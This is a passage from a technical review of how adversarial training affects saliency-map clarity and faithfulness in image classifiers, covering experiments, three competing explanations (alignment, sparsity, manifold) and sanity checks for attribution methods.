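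Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only slightly because the perturbation budget was small. Chalasani and colleagues list it as 1.0, which must mean one step on the 255-step brightness scale, an eighth of the usual budget.

The Gini index measures only how concentrated a saliency map is, so a map with all its brightness on one irrelevant pixel would get an almost perfect score.

### Skin lesions

In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) tested adversarial training on skin cancer diagnosis. They trained networks on 2,400 photographs, divided equally between melanomas, moles and benign keratoses (harmless growths). The standard network's saliency maps were noisy, while those of the adversarially trained, or robust, networks were sharper and lay mostly inside the lesion. On one melanoma, Integrated Gradients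 highlighted the areas where the colour varied, a common sign of the disease.

Margeloiu and colleagues used random noise as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. With a black baseline, a dark melanoma would appear to have almost no importance because it differs so little from black.

Margeloiu and colleagues judged the maps by eye and also published failures. Some maps of robust networks highlighted hairs or dark regions, and others were still noisy. Retraining the same network with a different random seed noticeably changed its maps, and a doctor who saw only one network's map could not know this. The researchers wrote that the method was not ready for real-world use.

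*Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2020) provides better evidence that doctors prefer such maps. Six experienced radiologists rated maps of X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, and found those from adversarially trained networks significantly more interpretable. These networks were also as accurate as standard ones, provided the dataset was large enough and the network normalised clean and adversarial images separately.

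### Whether the map stays the same

Bhusal and colleagues examined how much a saliency map changes when the input changes slightly and the predicted label stays the same. They trained three networks on each of Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette: a standard one, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with an extra smoothing step. They averaged their measurements over 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly.

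They first added random noise to each image and compared the saliency maps of the original and noisy versions using structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images look. On all three datasets, adversarial training made the two maps more alike.

Their second measure, relative output stability (ROS), compares the change in the map with the change in the network's scores:

$$\mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\ \varepsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

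Here $\phi$ is the saliency map, $z$ the list of class scores, and $x'$ any nearby image with the same predicted label. The division by $\phi(x)$ is pixel by pixel, and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a single pixel's importance doubles while the scores move by 0.1, the ratio is 10. A high ROS means the explanation changed a lot although the output hardly did, so lower is better.

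The table gives the results for the vanilla gradient.

| Dataset | Measure | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Clean accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | ROS | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | ROS | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
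| ImageNette | Clean accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| | Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | ROS | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made the maps much sparser but raised ROS by 9%. On ImageNette, where it reduced accuracy the most, the maps barely became sparser. Integrated Gradients showed the same pattern, with smaller gains in sparsity on the first two datasets.

Bhusal and colleagues concluded that adversarial training makes explanations less stable relative to the output. Part of the increase in ROS may come from its formula. Because ROS measures relative change, a pixel going from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as a 100% change, while one going from 1.00 to 1.01 counts as a 1% change. A sparse map has more dim pixels, so it can have a worse ROS without looking less stable. A robust network's scores should also change less when the image changes slightly, which shrinks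 the denominator and raises ROS. This could explain why the same maps became more stable on the first measure and less stable on the second.

The smoothing step works on feature maps, the grids of activations that show where in an image a layer has detected each pattern. After the network's first block of layers, it blurs every feature map slightly, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the originals:

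$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(\mathcal{G}_\sigma(A)\big)$$

$A$ is the stack of feature maps, $\mathcal{G}_\sigma$ is the blur and $\mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}$ is the mixing. The blur smooths abrupt differences between neighbouring activations, which would otherwise make the input gradient more erratic.

Smoothing kept nearly all of the gain in sparsity. It reversed most of the increase in ROS on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette, but almost none on CIFAR-10. It also lowered accuracy on ImageNette by another 4.2 points. The type of blur also matters. On Fashion-MNIST, a median filter reduced the vanilla gradient's ROS to 10.01, better than the standard network's, but raised the ROS of Integrated Gradients from 9.19 to 11.94.

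### What 65 people thought of the maps

Bhusal and colleagues then showed vanilla gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student saw maps from all three networks for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, without knowing which network had produced each map. They rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that the map gave enough information to understand the decision, and that they trusted the classification because of the map.

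| Network | Enough information | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Adversarial, smoothed | 3.33 | 3.14 |

Adversarial training accounted for most of the improvement, and smoothing barely increased trust. Even the best maps scored only slightly above the neutral answer of 3. When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed one easiest to understand, 27% chose the unsmoothed adversarial one, and 15% chose the standard one.

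These ratings measure how convincing the maps look. The students had no way of knowing which pixels the networks had used, so they could not tell whether a map was right.

Some students described the unsmoothed adversarial maps as "sharper but incomplete". An experiment in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) supports this description. It used artificial images in which some pixels distinguish the classes and others only show where the object is. With ℓ∞ adversarial training, the saliency maps highlighted 65.1% of the distinguishing pixels, up from 44.5%, with fewer false alarms. But when the scoring also counted the pixels that locate the object, the share highlighted fell from 9.9% to 6.4%, because adversarial training had dimmed relevant pixels along with the noise.

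### Choosing the shape of the gradient

Gong and colleagues also designed versions of adversarial training that produce particular kinds of map. For a small perturbation, the loss is approximately linear:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta^\top \nabla_x L(x)$$

If the attacker can change each input value by at most ε, the attack can increase the loss by at most about $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$, where $\|\nabla_x L\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Training on the worst perturbation is therefore roughly equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on that sum. A different limit on the attacker gives a different penalty, so a designer can choose the penalty first and then work out the corresponding attack.

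| What the attacker may do | What training penalises | Intended map |
|---|---|---|
| Change each value by at most ε | Sum of absolute gradients | A few bright pixels |
| Change each patch by at most ε in ℓ2 length | Sum of the patches' ℓ2 lengths | A few bright patches |
| Change each value freely up to a threshold, and at a rising cost beyond it | Sum of absolute gradients plus sum of squares (the "elastic net") | A few bright pixels that vary less between training runs |
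| Change pixels more cheaply where experts do not look | Squared gradients, mostly where experts do not look | A map that resembles the experts' gaze |

On ImageNette, the first version with ε = 0.01 raised the Gini index from 0.465 to 0.567, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 89.0% to 90.5%. Bhusal and colleagues found a much worse tradeoff between clear maps and accuracy on the same dataset. They used a different network and a multi-step attack instead of the one-step attack used here, so the accuracy lost in getting clear maps seems to depend heavily on how the training is done. The patch version gave smaller gains in sparsity. An elastic net gave a Gini index of 0.574 with 87.7% accuracy.

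When Gong and colleagues tried the seemingly simpler approach of adding the gradient penalty directly to the loss, the maps stayed unstructured. They attribute this to the difficulty of optimising such a loss. In their example, another shortcut, deleting the dim pixels after training, lowered the map's score for fidelity to the original gradient by more than 82%.

Adversarial training also reduced the kind of variation that Margeloiu and colleagues saw between random seeds. Gong and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starts, with a tenth of the training data exchanged. The two networks' saliency maps were more alike after adversarial training than after standard training, and most alike with the elastic net.

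The gaze version used photographs of birds and records of where experts had looked to identify the species. The overlap between the brightest 5% of the saliency map and the experts' gaze rose from 33.4% to 50.6%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. The training rewarded this overlap, so the increase does not mean that the network learned the experts' method on its own.

### How large a budget, and in which norm

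Adversarial training can produce clear saliency maps even with a small perturbation budget. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) compared ImageNet networks trained with a range of ℓ∞ budgets. As the budget shrank towards zero, the maps approached a sparse map rather than becoming gradually noisier. Only the network trained without adversarial examples had a noisy map.

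*On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) likewise reports that networks trained with a low perturbation budget have perceptually aligned gradients and about the same clean accuracy as standard networks, but little robustness. In Zhang and Zhu's experiments on Tiny ImageNet, training with 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by only 2.6 points and worked almost as well on repainted photographs as training with 8/255. But the network trained with 1/255 classified only 0.18% of images correctly when attacked at 8/255. A clear saliency map therefore doesn't show that a network will withstand an attack of the usual size.

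When Gong and colleagues raised the perturbation budget ε from 0.01 to 0.10, the Gini index rose from 0.567 to 0.655 and accuracy fell from 90.5% to 78.9%. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, found a similar tradeoff on CIFAR-10. Larger budgets generally improved how well gradients ranked the important pixels and lowered accuracy.

For the skin lesions, the clearest maps tended to come from ℓ2 budgets between 3 and 5, and the maps became very noisy from 8 upwards. The best budget varied from image to image. On one photograph, a network trained with a budget of 1 highlighted mainly the hairs, while networks trained with larger budgets highlighted the lesion.

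The norm used in the attack affects how sparse the gradients are. For example, the four-pixel gradients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both have an ℓ2 length of 1, so training against ℓ2 attacks, which penalises that length, penalises both equally. Training against ℓ∞ attacks penalises the sum of the absolute values, which is 1 for the first gradient and 2 for the second, so it penalises the spread-out gradient twice as much. But sparsity cannot be the only thing that makes a map clear, because Margeloiu and colleagues got their sharper maps with ℓ2 training.

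Adversarial training with PGD produces saliency maps with clear contours, but this effect requires an attack that changes pixel values. Zhang and Zhu also examined networks trained against spatial distortions, which move pixels instead. These networks were no more robust to PGD than standard ones, and their saliency maps lacked clear contours.

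## Why robust models have clearer gradients

Training against small changes to pixel values makes saliency maps clearer, although the training objective does not include saliency maps. Researchers have proposed three explanations. The alignment explanation is that an image can lie far from a network's decision boundary only if the gradient resembles the image. The sparsity explanation is that training against an attack indirectly penalises gradients that spread over many pixels. The manifold explanation is that robust networks stop responding to changes that do not occur in natural photographs, so their gradients consist of changes that a person can recognise.

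### Distance and alignment

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, began with a linear classifier for two classes. It chooses the class from the sign of a weighted total, $\langle x, z\rangle$, where $x$ is the image and $z$ the list of weights. The decision boundary consists of the images for which the total is zero. An attacker reaches it fastest by moving along the weights, where a step of length $t$ changes the total by $t\|z\|$. The distance from the image to the boundary is therefore

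$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, z\rangle|}{\|z\|}$$

The weights of a linear classifier are also its input gradient. Etmann and colleagues computed the same quantity from the gradient of any classifier's score $\Psi$ and called it the alignment:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla\Psi(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla\Psi(x)\|}$$

The alignment is the length of the image times the absolute cosine of the angle between image and gradient. It is largest when the saliency map is a scaled copy of the image, or its negative. Take an image of two pixels, $x = (3, 4)$, which has length 5:

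| Weights | $\langle x, z\rangle$ | $\lVert z\rVert$ | Distance and alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| (4, 3) | 24 | 5 | 4.8 |
| (5, 0) | 15 | 5 | 3 |

The three lists of weights differ only in direction. An attacker must move the image by 5 to change the label if the weights point in the same direction as the image, but only by 3 if the classifier ignores the second pixel. A saliency map that looks like noise is almost perpendicular to any photograph, so by this formula the photograph would lie very close to the boundary.

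Most classifiers also add a constant, the bias $b$, to the total. The distance becomes $|\langle x, z\rangle + b|/\|z\|$, while the alignment stays the same. With weights (3, 4) and a bias of −20, the score of the example image falls from 25 to 5 and its distance from 5 to 1, but its alignment is still 5.

Deep networks have biases in every layer. Without them, a network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, would behave much like the linear example. Doubling every pixel value would double every score, and it follows that each score would equal $\langle x, \nabla\Psi(x)\rangle$. With biases there is a remainder $\beta$, which collects their contributions:

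$$\Psi(x) = \langle x, \nabla\Psi(x)\rangle + \beta(x)$$

With more than two classes, what matters is the score of the predicted class minus that of its closest rival. Let $g$ be the gradient of this difference, and $\alpha^\dagger$ and $\beta^\dagger$ its alignment and remainder. Etmann and colleagues proved that the distance $\tilde\rho$, estimated by treating the network as linear near the image, satisfies

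$$\tilde\rho(x) \le \alpha^\dagger(x) + \frac{|\beta^\dagger(x)|}{\|g\|}$$

If the biases contribute little, an image far from the boundary must have a well-aligned gradient, but an image with a well-aligned gradient can still be close to the boundary, as in the example with a bias of −20. Distance from the boundary is even less closely related to an ordinary saliency map, because such a map usually shows the gradient of only the predicted class's score.

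To test the explanation, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet50 on ImageNet with seven settings. They made the networks robust by penalising large loss gradients rather than by adversarial training. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the boundary. On MNIST, it rose until the median distance reached about 2.4, then levelled off. At about the same point, the part of the score difference that came from the pixels fell abruptly from nearly all of it to less than half. The theory accounts well for the levelling off, since most of the score difference then came from the biases.

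The results for individual images are less favourable. On MNIST, images farther from the boundary had higher alignment, but ImageNet showed no visible correlation. The ImageNet network's gradients pointed away from the image about as often as towards it, and the median alignment rose because the values became more spread out in both directions. Etmann and colleagues attributed the missing correlation to the network's non-linearity. In line with this, the alignment term grew from less than 55% of the upper bound to almost 85% as the ImageNet networks became more robust, so they became more like the linear example.

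Alignment also depends on the pixel value that represents black. Suppose someone subtracts (3, 4) from every image and sets the bias to 25 to compensate. The classifier with weights (3, 4) makes the same decisions as before, and its saliency map is identical. The example image is still at distance 5 from the boundary, but it is now (0, 0), so its alignment is 0. Alignment therefore can't be the same as the clarity a person sees in the map. A related problem affects MNIST, where the background is 0 and adds nothing to $\langle x, \nabla\Psi(x)\rangle$. Correctly marking the gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8 therefore doesn't increase a map's alignment.

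### How an attack acts as a penalty

The sparsity explanation builds on the approximation that Gong and colleagues used to shape saliency maps, in which a limit on the attacker acts as a penalty on the gradient. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss, so that a small perturbation $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\delta^\top g$. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker gains most from the FGSM step, in which each value contributes $\varepsilon|g_i|$:

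$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \delta^\top g = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon\|g\|_1$$

Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker's best move is along the gradient, $\delta = \varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$, which raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. If $g = (3, -4)$ and ε is 0.1, the ℓ∞ attacker changes the pixels by (0.1, −0.1) and raises the loss by 0.7. The ℓ2 attacker changes them by (0.06, −0.08) and raises it by 0.5. The norm that measures the increase in loss is the dual of the norm that limits the attack.

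*Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that both formulas are correct up to an error of order ε². The error can still be large for an ℓ∞ attack on many pixels. For a smooth loss, Gong and colleagues bound this error by a constant times the squared ℓ2 length of the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can have an ℓ2 length of about 55ε, because it can change all 3,072 values. The approximation is therefore more reliable when ε is well below the usual 8/255.

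A penalty on $\|g\|_1$ favours sparse gradients because it keeps pushing small values towards zero. If the second value of the gradient (1, 0.1) is reduced to 0.09, the ℓ1 norm falls by 0.01, as it would for the same reduction in the first value. The ℓ2 norm falls by only about 0.001, so an ℓ2 penalty does little to push small values all the way to zero.

### A theorem for two-layer networks

The derivation shows what adversarial training penalises, but a penalty may have little influence on the network that training finally produces. Lunk and colleagues therefore studied the trained network itself. They considered ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes, and a close relative of adversarial training that minimises the sum of three terms:

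- the average loss on clean examples;
- ε times a measure of vulnerability, which is the distance an attacker can push the score towards the wrong class, divided by ε and averaged over the examples;
- λ times the sum of the squared weights, a common penalty known as weight decay.

The theorem describes what happens as the numbers of training examples and neurons grow while ε and λ shrink to zero. The best networks under this objective then approach a Bayes classifier, meaning one with the lowest loss that any classifier could achieve on the data. (Strictly, some subsequence of the networks does.) There may be many such classifiers. The one that the networks approach has the smallest value of

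$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla f(x)\|_*\big] + \alpha\,[f]$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm, which is the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ attacks. The term $[f]$ measures how large a network's weights must be to represent $f$, and $\alpha$ is the limit of λ/ε.

With a tiny perturbation budget, training therefore still puts accuracy first, but among equally accurate classifiers it selects one with a small gradient. Without a budget, training doesn't favor small gradients. This may be why Lunk and colleagues' ImageNet maps stayed sparse as the budget shrank and were noisy only without adversarial training.

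The theorem needs strong assumptions. The budget must shrink slowly as the dataset grows. One permitted choice is to use as many neurons as examples and set both ε and λ to $n^{-1/3}$ for $n$ examples, which is 0.1 for a thousand examples and 0.01 for a million. Training must also find the best network, or nearly so. The objective matches Mądry and colleagues' only for certain loss functions, and the proof does not cover deep networks or more than two classes. The theorem also assumes that examples can occur anywhere in the input space, but most combinations of pixel values look like static and never occur as photographs.

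Experiments suggest that the effect does not depend on all of these conditions. Lunk and colleagues measured sparsity with the Hoyer index, which for a saliency map $v$ with $d$ values is

$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \|v\|_1/\|v\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

The index is 0 if all values in the map have the same size and 1 if only one differs from zero. Multiplying the whole map by a constant leaves the index unchanged. This matters because adversarial training makes gradients smaller overall, so more values would fall below any fixed threshold even if the pattern stayed the same.

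For two-layer networks that distinguish frogs from ships, the index was about 0.12 after standard training, with or without weight decay. It was 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 after training with the objective from the theorem. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on ImageNet, the index rose with the ℓ∞ budget. The theorem does not apply to these deeper networks, and Lunk and colleagues kept weight decay fixed instead of shrinking it with ε. The gradients were only loosely "sparse", because most values were very close to zero but very few were exactly zero.

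Sparsity does little to explain which pixels remain bright, so something else must make them follow the outlines of objects. The ℓ1 norm depends only on the sizes of the gradient's values, so it is the same whether a few bright pixels are scattered at random or arranged along the outline of a dog.

### Changes that no photograph would show

The manifold explanation starts from the fact that photographs occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Researchers picture this part as a thin curved surface, or manifold. Some small changes to a photograph, such as turning a dog's head slightly or lightening its fur, keep it on the surface, while others, such as adding static, move it off. A gradient that points along the manifold is made up of natural changes, so a person can recognise something in it, whereas one that points off the manifold looks like noise.

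Kim and colleagues looked for this difference in adversarial examples. They trained a network to compress natural images into a few numbers and rebuild them. Because the network had learned to rebuild only natural images, the distance between an adversarial example and its rebuilt version roughly measured how far the example lay from the manifold. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial examples made for robust networks lay closer to the manifold than those made for standard networks, and they were closer still when the robust networks were trained with a larger budget.

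Kim and colleagues conjectured that standard networks have tilted decision boundaries. In their two-dimensional example, the data varied widely in one direction (a variance of 0.1) and hardly at all in the other (0.0002). A standard network separated the two classes perfectly, but its boundary was tilted, so the shortest way across it led into a region with no data. Adversarial training straightened the boundary, so the shortest way across led towards the other class. The same may not hold for images, which have thousands of pixels.

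Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of a network's gradient lies along the data manifold. They generated handwritten digits of 1,024 pixels from only ten adjustable numbers, so they knew exactly which directions led along the manifold. Their score was the length of the gradient's component along the manifold divided by the gradient's full length. A random direction would score about $\sqrt{10/1024} \approx 0.1$. The standard network averaged 0.31, and a network trained against ℓ2 attacks averaged 0.68. Adversarial training also raised the score on the three other datasets they tested. A score of 0.68 still means that only about 46% of the gradient's squared length lay along the manifold.

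People seem to prefer gradients that follow the manifold. In 600 comparisons, Bordt and colleagues showed participants two saliency maps for the same digit and asked which was more structured. Participants chose the map that scored higher for following the manifold 315 times and the lower-scoring map 143 times, although the average scores were only 0.38 and 0.32.

Bordt and colleagues also found that accuracy alone does not produce such gradients. They built a task where a classifier makes no mistakes, yet nearly half of its gradients are perpendicular to the manifold. During training on the digits, the standard network's gradients quickly moved towards the manifold, then drifted away as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented this drift.

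### Why training removes the noise first

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, connected these observations to robustness. Add a small random change $u$ to an image, and the score changes by about $u^\top g$, where $g$ is now the gradient of the score. Split the gradient into a part along the manifold, $g_{\text{on}}$, and a part perpendicular to it, $g_{\text{off}}$. Noise that leads off the manifold interacts only with $g_{\text{off}}$, so for very small noise

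$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u) - f(x))^2\big]} = \frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

If the manifold runs along the first of two pixels and the gradient is (2, 1), noise in the second pixel accounts for 1/5 of the average squared change in the score. Such noise has no effect on a network's score exactly when the gradient points along the manifold.

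The equation does not explain why robust training would produce that property, since an attacker may change the image in any direction. Srinivas and colleagues' answer is that the two parts of the gradient have different costs. A penalty on the squared gradient splits neatly:

$$\lambda\|g\|^2 = \lambda\|g_{\text{on}}\|^2 + \lambda\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2$$

The network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell a cat from a dog, so reducing $g_{\text{on}}$ raises the ordinary loss. Reducing $g_{\text{off}}$ does not raise it, because the training images never vary off the manifold. For example, if the second pixel is 0 in every image, a linear classifier's second weight has no effect on its accuracy, and any penalty on the weights will remove that weight. Srinivas and colleagues did not prove that deep networks behave the same way.

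The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found complicate this argument. These faint patterns help to classify natural photographs, so a network that ignores them loses useful information. The method that Srinivas and colleagues used to estimate the manifold describes each CIFAR-10 image with only 128 numbers. It probably discards many of the faint patterns, in which case sensitivity to useful non-robust features would count as sensitivity off the manifold. This may be one reason why robust networks are usually less accurate in practice, although in theory removing $g_{\text{off}}$ should not reduce accuracy.

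Srinivas and colleagues also expected robust models to have small gradients on parts of the image that are natural but irrelevant. If cats and dogs appear in front of the same backgrounds, the background carries no information about the label. They proved that a Bayes classifier's gradient is then zero on the background, which contributes equally to every class and cancels out. To test robust networks, they placed the letter A above or below handwritten digits and added noise to either the letter or the digit. A standard ResNet18 was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained one. When backgrounds help predict the label, as they often do in datasets with many varied classes, even an ideal classifier would have gradients spread across the whole image.

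### Too little and too much robustness

On CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks to many degrees of robustness. They added random changes of a fixed size along and off the estimated manifold, and measured how much the output moved. To judge the gradients, they used a diffusion model to compute the direction in which a small change would make the image more probable. They compared this direction with the gradient using LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity that agrees well with human judgement. They described three regimes:

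| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | Normal | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | Normal | High | Clearest |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Low | Falls steeply | Unclear again |

Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to changes off the manifold than to changes along it. As robust training became stronger, sensitivity off the manifold fell steadily, while sensitivity along it hardly changed at first, as the earlier argument predicts. Beyond a certain point, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and so did accuracy. The gradients became more similar to the diffusion model's direction, then less similar.

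The same pattern appeared with ℓ2 adversarial training, a penalty on the gradient and training with random noise, so a model can have clear gradients without training on adversarial examples. On a 64 by 64 pixel version of ImageNet, strong adversarial training also made the gradients worse again. Margeloiu and colleagues' skin lesion maps fit this account, since they became very noisy at the largest ℓ2 budgets.

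The peak shows where the gradients most resemble those of a diffusion model. Srinivas and colleagues used the diffusion model as a substitute for a true Bayes classifier, whose gradients nobody can compute for photographs, so the accuracy of the term "Bayes-aligned" depends on how good the substitute is.

### Where the explanations disagree

A two-pixel example shows how the sparsity and manifold explanations differ. Suppose every natural image lies along the direction (2, 1), so the first pixel is always twice as bright as the second. The three gradients below all give the same score for any particular natural image, because $2a + b = 5$ for each gradient $(a, b)$.

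| Gradient | ℓ2 norm | ℓ1 norm | Share of length along the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 3.16 | 4 | 0.71 |
| (2, 1) | 2.24 | 3 | 1.00 |
| (2.5, 0) | 2.50 | 2.5 | 0.89 |

Training against ℓ2 attacks favours (2, 1), which lies exactly along the manifold. Training against ℓ∞ attacks favours (2.5, 0), which is sparse but slightly off the manifold. Both steer the model away from (3, −1). In this example, robust training in either norm brings the gradient closer to the manifold.

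Real networks show a similar difference. Kim and colleagues described the gradients of ℓ∞-trained networks as very sparse but discontinuous, and those of ℓ2-trained networks as smooth but less sparse. Lunk and colleagues tested the difference more directly by training ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 attacks. The networks became more robust and the ℓ1 norm of their gradients fell, but the Hoyer index did not rise, and it declined at larger budgets.

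They found the same in a two-dimensional task where the labels inside a central square were random, so all boundaries through the square were equally accurate. Standard training produced a jagged boundary. After ℓ∞ training, parts of the boundary ran parallel to the axes, where the gradient depends on only one of the two inputs. After ℓ2 training, the boundary was simpler than the standard one but ran roughly diagonally.

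These results are good evidence for the sparsity explanation, which correctly predicted when the effect would disappear. They also show its limits, because ℓ2 training produces clear saliency maps without making them sparser. The manifold explanation applies to both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training, while the sparsity explanation accounts for the additional sparsity from ℓ∞ training.

The two explanations also make different predictions for large perturbation budgets. If a larger budget acts as a heavier ℓ1 penalty, the gradient should keep getting sparser, and it did in Lunk and colleagues' ℓ∞ experiments. The manifold explanation predicts that gradients will stop improving once the network becomes insensitive to natural changes, as Srinivas and colleagues found. A gradient map can therefore keep getting sparser after it stops getting clearer.

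Only the alignment explanation predicts that, within one network, an image farther from the decision boundary will have a saliency map that looks more like the image. This prediction failed on ImageNet, so alignment is the weakest of the three explanations for photographs. It also makes the more modest prediction that average alignment rises with average robustness, but we would expect the same if robust gradients simply contained less noise.

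The manifold explanation also predicts that an image should stay realistic as someone changes it by following a robust network's gradient, because each step should be a natural change. Following a sparse gradient need not keep the image realistic. Tsipras and colleagues' pictures of one class turning into another support this prediction. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) also supports it. The paper studied attacks that try to reconstruct people's faces from a trained model. The gradients of adversarially trained models traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face, and more robust models tended to leak more of a person's appearance.

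The prediction mostly fails when the starting point is not a photograph. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and followed the gradients of 18 CIFAR-10 networks until each network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. They then estimated the number of independent directions in which the generated images varied. Natural images of one class varied in about 10 directions. The generated images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions for a standard network, and still in about 250 for the most robust networks.

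Nearly all of these images looked like noise. Only the most robust networks produced recognisable ones, and only for a few classes, such as horses, dogs and deer. A network with a robust accuracy of 43.21%, close to that of Mądry and colleagues' model, produced no recognisable images. Adversarial training uses only images within a small distance of real photographs, so it may keep gradients close to the manifold near those photographs and have much less effect elsewhere.

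## Whether a clearer saliency map is a truer one

A saliency map can be clear and still be wrong about what the network uses. If someone traced the outline of every dog in a set of photographs and presented the tracings as saliency maps, most viewers would find them convincing, even though the tracings would not depend on the network at all. A map is faithful if it reflects what the model uses, and nobody can judge that by eye. The 65 students who preferred robust networks' maps rated only how informative and trustworthy the maps seemed. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of research on robustness, noted that claims about robust models matching human perception rested mostly on visualisations.

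The vanilla gradient shows, by definition, which pixels would change the score if altered very slightly. But people usually read a saliency map as showing which parts of the image the prediction depends on, and the gradient can be a poor guide to that.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a method's maps depend on the network at all. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and recomputes the map at each stage. If the map stays the same throughout, it cannot depend on anything the network learned. The second test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised over 95% of them. If a method gives much the same map for this network as for one trained on the real labels, the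 method cannot explain how images relate to labels.

The vanilla gradient passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation failed. It discards negative values while computing the gradient, and its crisp maps stayed the same even when every weight was random. The maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

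For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. A bird's outline was still visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by magnitude stayed similar. When they ranked pixels by signed values instead, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they began randomising layers. The method multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and a baseline, so the image's shapes appear in the map regardless of what the network has learned.

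Robust networks' maps also follow edges, but the edge-detector objection does not apply to their vanilla gradients. A standard and a robust network with the same architecture give very different gradients for the same photograph, so the clear contours must come from the learned weights.

Passing these tests is weak evidence that a map is faithful, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also suggests that randomizing the weights may make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier, which alone could change the map. Researchers still use the weight-randomization test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

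*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares saliency maps from two networks that should have the same map. The networks give identical outputs, but one takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other takes the same images shifted to between −1 and 0. Vanilla gradients were identical for the two networks. Integrated Gradients gave different maps when the baseline was zero, which is black for one network and white for the other, but the same map when the baseline was a black image for both.

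### Adding the same function to every score

Even a method that passes all these tests can highlight pixels that have no effect on the prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed this with the softmax function, which most classifiers use to turn class scores $f_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

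Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 3 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", which makes the probabilities 88% and 12%. Now add ten times the brightness of one corner pixel to both scores. If that brightness is 0.5, the scores become 8 and 6, but the probabilities are still 88% and 12%. The same holds for any image, so the new network makes exactly the same predictions as the old one. Yet the gradient of each score has grown by 10 at the corner pixel, which may now be the brightest point in the saliency map. In general, for any function $g$,

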